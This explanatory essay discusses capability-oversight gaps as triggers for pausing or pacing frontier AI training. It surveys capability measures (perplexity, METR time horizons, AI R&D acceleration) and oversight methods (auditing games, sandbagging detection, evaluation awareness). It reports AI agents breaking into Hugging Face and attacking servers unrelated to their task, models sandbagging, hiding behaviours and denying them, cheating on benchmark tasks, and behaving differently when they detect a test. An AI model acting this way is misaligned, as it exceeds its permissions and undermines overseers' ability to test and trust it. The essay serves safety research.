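# Using the gap between AI capability and human oversight to decide when to shift effort to safety or pause training

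## The idea and the terms it needs

The capability-oversight gap is the amount by which people's ability to understand, test, monitor and restrict an AI model falls short of what the model's capability requires. Several leading AI developers, and many of their critics, now want this gap to determine how fast the field moves. In its simplest form, their rule is that if a model's capability outgrows people's ability to oversee it, its developer should move effort to safety work or stop training until that ability catches up. The rule concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, so it would bind only the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

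People who accept the first half of the rule still disagree about the second. A pause is a halt to some named activity, such as a training run, until a stated condition holds. Pacing slows the growth of capability without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for pacing, meaning that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced that Anthropic had put off its next big training run. The two positions are compatible, since a company can pause one activity to slow its overall capability growth.

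Pacing may not make AI progress very slow. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto the car. Dean Ball, who signed an industry letter on pacing in July 2026, says in the same post that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

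### How a frontier model is made, and what a pause can stop

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a very large neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Nobody designs the resulting abilities one by one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 that these abilities emerge as prediction improves and that developers cannot easily foresee them. GPT-4, for instance, turned out to be good at working through a problem in writing. OpenAI then trained that ability deliberately, which led to today's "reasoning models".

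That deliberate training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score doesn't capture what the researchers want, a model can score well without behaving as they intended. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report on unreleased models, centres on this problem.

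Next, the company's own staff use the model, partly to build the next one. Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that a company's best model seems to spend weeks or even months in internal use before the public gets access to it. Release is the last stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards in much the same way, into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

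A pause can act at any of these points, with different effects. Anthropic chose the first, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest while continuing smaller research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But pretrained models can still improve through reinforcement learning, and people in the field disagree about how much recent progress comes from it. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of new abilities and everything after it as a way to draw them out. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, attributes the latest leaps in mathematics and hacking mostly to more training on long tasks after pretraining. If Hammond is right, a company could suspend pretraining and keep improving its models at nearly the same pace for some time.

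OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Amodei's waiting period applies later still, to internal use of the trained model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on the industry.

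Holding back the release is the narrowest of these measures. It keeps a dangerous tool from customers, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Those agents were running on unreleased models inside OpenAI's own test environment. Press reports sometimes confuse the stages. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* first reports that Anthropic had delayed the "release" of a model and only later correctly identifies the delayed step as pretraining. Readers of any announcement about a pause therefore need to check which activity has stopped and what the company is still doing.

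### The vocabulary of oversight

Interpretability means examining a model's internal workings to find out what it is computing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement under which researchers from the company Goodfire will do this inside OpenAI, analysing models during training runs to find faults.

In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks and observe its behavior from the outside. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, they may ask it to break into a practice server. The results cover only the situations the testers thought of. They are also less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and Pachocki expects it to grow.

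Monitoring means observing a model while it trains or does real work. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). One common method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can tell from that reasoning, and from the model's actions, what the model is doing or intends to do.

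Alignment is the work of making a model follow the goals and limits its developers set. A model is aligned in this respect if it could break into a stranger's server but doesn't because nobody asked it to. Amodei points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task, so they were not aligned in this respect.

Control limits a model's access and actions in case alignment has failed. These limits should hold even if the model has harmful aims. OpenAI, for example, trains its models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company combines isolation with monitoring because the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

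A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on arguments of this type. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and admits that matching the rigour of those industries is hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A current assignment at OpenAI gives an idea of what one might contain. The testing company Apollo Research will examine four claims, listed by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

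- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring such subversion out;
- no model has attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because clean records from months of internal use mean little if subversion would have left no trace in them. Developers worry more about losing monitorability than about a poor result on a single test because the loss weakens evidence they have already gathered.

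Oversight capacity consists of interpretability, evaluation, monitoring and control. Alignment is separate, because a model might behave well even if nobody can verify that it does. Under the gap rule, the developer would still have to shift effort to safety or pause training in that case, because the developer would be relying on luck.

### Measurement, threshold, trigger and response

A measurement is a reading of AI capability or human oversight. A threshold is a level of either at which new duties or limits begin. A trigger is an observation that sets off a specified action under a rule agreed beforehand. That action is called the response.

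Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 can be described with all four terms. He measures capability by perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity (the logarithm of perplexity) of about 0.76 on the company's own test data, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading chains of thought. If they chose 0.70, a figure used here only for illustration, then 0.76 would be a measurement and 0.70 the threshold. The trigger would be a model in training reaching 0.70 before the milestone is met, and the response would be to stop the run.

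In this scheme, a capability reading alone does not stop training. A developer that had reached the monitoring milestone could continue past 0.70. The trigger requires readings of both capability and oversight, whereas a rule based only on capability would limit capability regardless of the gap.

Some triggers don't depend on a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's current training arrangements, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, regardless of the model's capabilities. A company can also respond without any trigger. Lotz reports that Amodei says Anthropic delayed because it decided to demand a higher standard of alignment and security than it had yet reached, and insists that no security incident or credible concern of one prompted the delay. That decision may well have been sound, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether a company's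 managers exercised good judgement than whether the company obeyed a trigger it had published.

### Where the idea came from, and who holds it now

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of an international body, to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". Later in 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, which promised a pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and other companies followed. On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*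 (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories warned that capability might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's first essay on 12 September, within nine hours of its publication. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become "increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". Pachocki expects AI to speed up research on alignment and monitoring too, but probably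 not as much as it could speed up pretraining. Exame relays interviews that the news site Axios held with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which staff described some unreleased models as more capable and harder to control in internal tests.

These people have seen models that outsiders have not, and slowing down costs their employers money, so their testimony deserves weight, though it is still only testimony. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the White House, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose their appeal as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield the leading firms from competitors. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds an argument from the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks that a slowdown would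 suit the laboratories financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. It also notes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from selling AI chips, sees no need for a slowdown. Since all sides have interests at stake, their motives cannot settle whether oversight is falling behind.

Governments have so far been less receptive than the companies. President Trump has been sceptical of calls for a slowdown, and Berkowitz saw no comparable shift in China. The White House has accepted milder steps. In its Accord on Super Intelligence, it advocated outside evaluators similar to those Amodei had asked for, and it set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Support is stronger elsewhere in American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded that the companies pause now, as they once promised they would, and California has sued OpenAI over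 what its attorney general calls a "loss of control". According to The Business Times, the Democratic victories in November's midterm elections have also made federal safety legislation more likely.

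## Measuring how capable a model is

The possible measures for a capability threshold become available at different points in a model's development and use. A company knows how much computing power a training run will use before the run starts, and it can track perplexity during the run. It can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test, and it learns whether the model speeds up research only after staff have started using it. The later measures are more closely related to the dangers people worry about, but by the time they are available, a pause can prevent less of the model's training and use.

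### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. Frontier developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models. But they choose it before training starts, so a compute limit could apply before a dangerous model exists.

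Compute is an incomplete measure of capability because better training methods get more out of the same amount. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. A rule based only on the growth of compute would have missed the acceleration.

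Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it. Reasoning models give better answers when they think for longer, and 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how companies went from no thinking time to about a minute in 2024 and 2025. It sets out an argument that this was mostly a one-off gain, because the world doesn't have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten or a hundred minutes. That limit is more reassuring about everyday use than about a company that runs its best model for days on a few problems it considers important.

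### Perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average, 0.768, is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is exp(0.768), or about 2.15. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that perplexity is 10 when a model has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, and 1 when it predicts every token with certainty.

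Pachocki's 22 November essay for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the company's results on this measure from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

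| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive written reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's model at about 0.76 | 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
| The range Pachocki is wary of | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

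Perplexity fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of the drop to long-running research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has already made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. He likes perplexity because it has stayed informative from GPT-2 to today, while ordinary tests became too easy within a few years. OpenAI's leaders called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" when they proposed shared thresholds based on it.

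Pachocki admits four weaknesses, and the most serious for a trigger is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet METR estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a human about 4 minutes, while GPT-5.2 had the same chance on tasks that take about 6 hours (collected in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A perplexity limit set a little beyond GPT-4 could have gone unreached while the length of these tasks grew ninetyfold.

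Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which train and test on different data. Companies also cut text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so a score can change when the model is no better or worse. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that cuts the text) and had access to the test text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which divides by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens. That would fix the token problem, but outsiders still could not verify OpenAI's figures because they come from private code, as Diario TI notes. If OpenAI published the code, rivals could train on it. An independent body could hold the test text and run the measurements.

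The remaining two weaknesses make it hard to choose a perplexity threshold. First, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and developers cannot foresee which abilities will appear at which score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Second, nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will accompany larger leaps in ability. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore allow larger and larger leaps in ability between one threshold and the next.

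### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of bringing out abilities that a model already has, through better prompts, tools or further training. For example, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls an OpenAI project called RLSlow, which used training to unlock pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. In mid-2023 it produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up this training. Anyone testing the same pretrained models without it would have recorded weaker performance and might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

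A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. The model may also have refused the task, or recognised the test and held back. A high score is better evidence, provided the model did not cheat. The uncertainty about low scores matters a great deal for a rule that stops training, because a developer who wants to stay under the threshold has little reason to pay for tests that could show how far the model exceeds it. A sensible rule would set the threshold some way below the level of capability that worries people, and would require testers to repeat their work whenever somebody found a better way to use the model.

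### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses capability as a length of human work. People with relevant skills first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

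Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A curve through those two points gives b ≈ 0.41, which implies a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task. For the best public models of early 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR thought companies' internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

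Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. He is right about models that are given a project to complete unsupervised. But an attacker who can try again after each failure doesn't need an 80% success rate. A threshold for hacking could reasonably use the 50% figure, while one for unsupervised research should require much more reliability.

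METR needs tasks that the best models fail, or it cannot tell where their ability ends. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model's time horizon. Cheating makes the problem worse. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

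In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. With a threshold at 40 hours, the same model could have been well below the threshold or far above it.

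Building harder tasks does not easily solve this problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested, and the post predicts that METR may struggle to make new tasks long enough. METR's newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November, and its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". It has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR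 had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

There are also doubts about time horizons as a measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes to OpenAI o1's 40 minutes fell within that easier range, so anyone who projects that pace forward may misjudge when models will reach a threshold set in hours or days.

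Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. Its original tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports that criticism with data from OpenAI's own research work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any two-day job, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where a task can be self-contained and success easy to check. METR's *Featured Research* also lists an analysis of nine benchmarks, in fields including science, robotics and self-driving, that found rates of improvement broadly similar to those on METR's software tasks.

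### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It uses a statistical method to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Epoch can then compare an old model with a new one even if every test that suited the old model is too easy for the new one. It scored GPT-4 at 125.8 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167. Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

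One badly designed test is less likely to distort a broad index, but the index's units have no meaning outside it, so nobody can say that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 170. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leading models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The index is more useful for measuring changes in pace. If scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before, that ratio is the same whatever unit the index uses. The comparison still depends on whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom, and there is no independent way to check that.

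### Tests for dangerous abilities

A developer can also test directly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or improving AI systems. It then doesn't have to guess what a perplexity of 2 or an index score of 170 means for public safety. Developers usually use the results to assign the model a capability level. OpenAI has put GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for AI self-improvement, according to Diario TI.

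But developers have to know what to test for, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities he expects next. Poor elicitation is especially risky here because a company that misses an ability may leave out the safeguards for it. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In the Hugging Face attack, the harm came before OpenAI had a result to act on.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

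The ability to build better AI should be measured separately because it could lead models to reach every other threshold sooner. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without working on the ones that limit the overall pace.

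Staff estimates have a similar problem. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast but did not speed up the other half, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, which is only 1.8 times as fast overall. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly for this reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

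Experiments avoid some of these problems but create others. METR (2026) found that its comparison of developers working with and without AI was losing the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants AI and the same task of making a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one task and two models.

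Another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher deliver the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI delivers more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model improved the speed by about 1.5%. A low figure on such a heavily optimised problem doesn't rule out large gains elsewhere in a laboratory.

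Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. Its public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below that level. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

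That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Using the company's version of the Epoch index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering the evidence more widely, it judged that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. The index could exaggerate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Including unreleased models also affected the result; the acceleration given in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times.

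A threshold of two falls inside all of these ranges. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but a company that preferred to keep going could point to the lower end of the same estimates. Waiting for more data would narrow the range, but faster progress would continue for several more months in the meantime.

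Outsiders have even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis of where it stands against its safety policy.

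## Measuring how well people can understand, test and monitor a model

Oversight capacity has no single score comparable to perplexity or the time horizon. Researchers measure its parts separately, usually with problems whose answers they already know. They might plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it, or tell a model to misbehave and see whether a monitor notices. The success rate depends on both the overseers and the model, so it can fall when a new model arrives even if the overseers are as good as before.

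### Interpretability and the search for planted flaws

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a frontier model, usually nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Auditing exercises remove that uncertainty by having one group train a flaw into a model and a second group look for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes one such exercise.

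*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) followed that example but added models without the flaw that were designed to look as if they had it. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The flaw was sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Two of the five models sandbagged. The other three did not, but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

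The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern such as deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. The probes had rightly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the innocent models' odd behavior, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two out of five correctly, below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

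More encouragingly, the exercise found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A developer who only wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can use the higher score in either case. But the sandbagging models had been directly trained to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to restore.

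Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and then to deny it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

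The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised that to 58% without looking inside the audited model. Interpretability tools helped less, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored or could not separate from noise. A skilled person might have made better use of those clues, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how much interpretability can achieve.

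The detection rate an audit needs depends on how likely the flaw was before the audit and how much harm it could do. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to about 0.6%. A 4.5% risk might be acceptable for a chatbot without access to tools, but it would be weak support for letting a model work unsupervised on its successor.

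Developers have so far used interpretability mostly to explain behaviour they already know about. They report the results in system cards, the documents on abilities and safety that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Its interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding is useful because it makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely and helps the developer work out what kind of training might help. But Anthropic used tests of the model's behaviour to rank it against earlier ones.

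*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, describes how researchers broke down the internal activity of the earlier Mythos Preview into recognisable concepts, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and then checked which of them influenced what the model did. This can show that a concept was active during a suspicious action, but it cannot rule out the presence of dangerous concepts, because researchers may fail to find one or to recognise what it means.

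### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Researchers can also use interpretability to check the tests themselves. Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal signals that appear when Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to the model's system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it detects a test, so the ordinary results overstated how well it behaves. The other is that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

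OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar effect in 2025 by changing the model's written reasoning. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed reasoning about being tested and fell when they added it.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls it unprompted when a model mentions a test without being asked, and prompted when someone asks the model whether it is looking at a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured the prompted kind in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

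The overall result is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could leave another close to guessing. They also found that about 11% of the variation in the scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them. Without a correction for this, a ranking of models by awareness could be wrong.

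These scores measure what a model can recognise when someone asks. During ordinary work, a model might never consider the question, or might consider it without changing its behaviour. Measuring awareness without prompting comes closer to normal conditions, but the rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that visible awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very little visible awareness in tasks where models could cheat.

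Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Models seldom receive invitations to sabotage an AI company in real life, so such an invitation looks more like a test than an ordinary programming task does. AISI thinks some awareness may be unavoidable for that reason. Better acting and more realistic files can't solve the problem when the situation itself reveals the test. The dangers that matter most to a decision about pausing often involve these rare, high-stakes situations, so models are especially likely to recognize the tests for them.

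Written signs that a model knows it is being tested also give only a minimum estimate of its awareness, since it can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic acknowledged this for Mythos 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review of a related model's card, argues that Anthropic's methods underestimated awareness. It adds that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may have reflected shared assumptions.

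A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation can be harmed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

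### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra established

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with unusually detailed evidence about its own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows large improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and left vulnerable servers nearby that were not part of the task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted substantial attacks on those servers in 55.4% of runs, while Astra mounted none.

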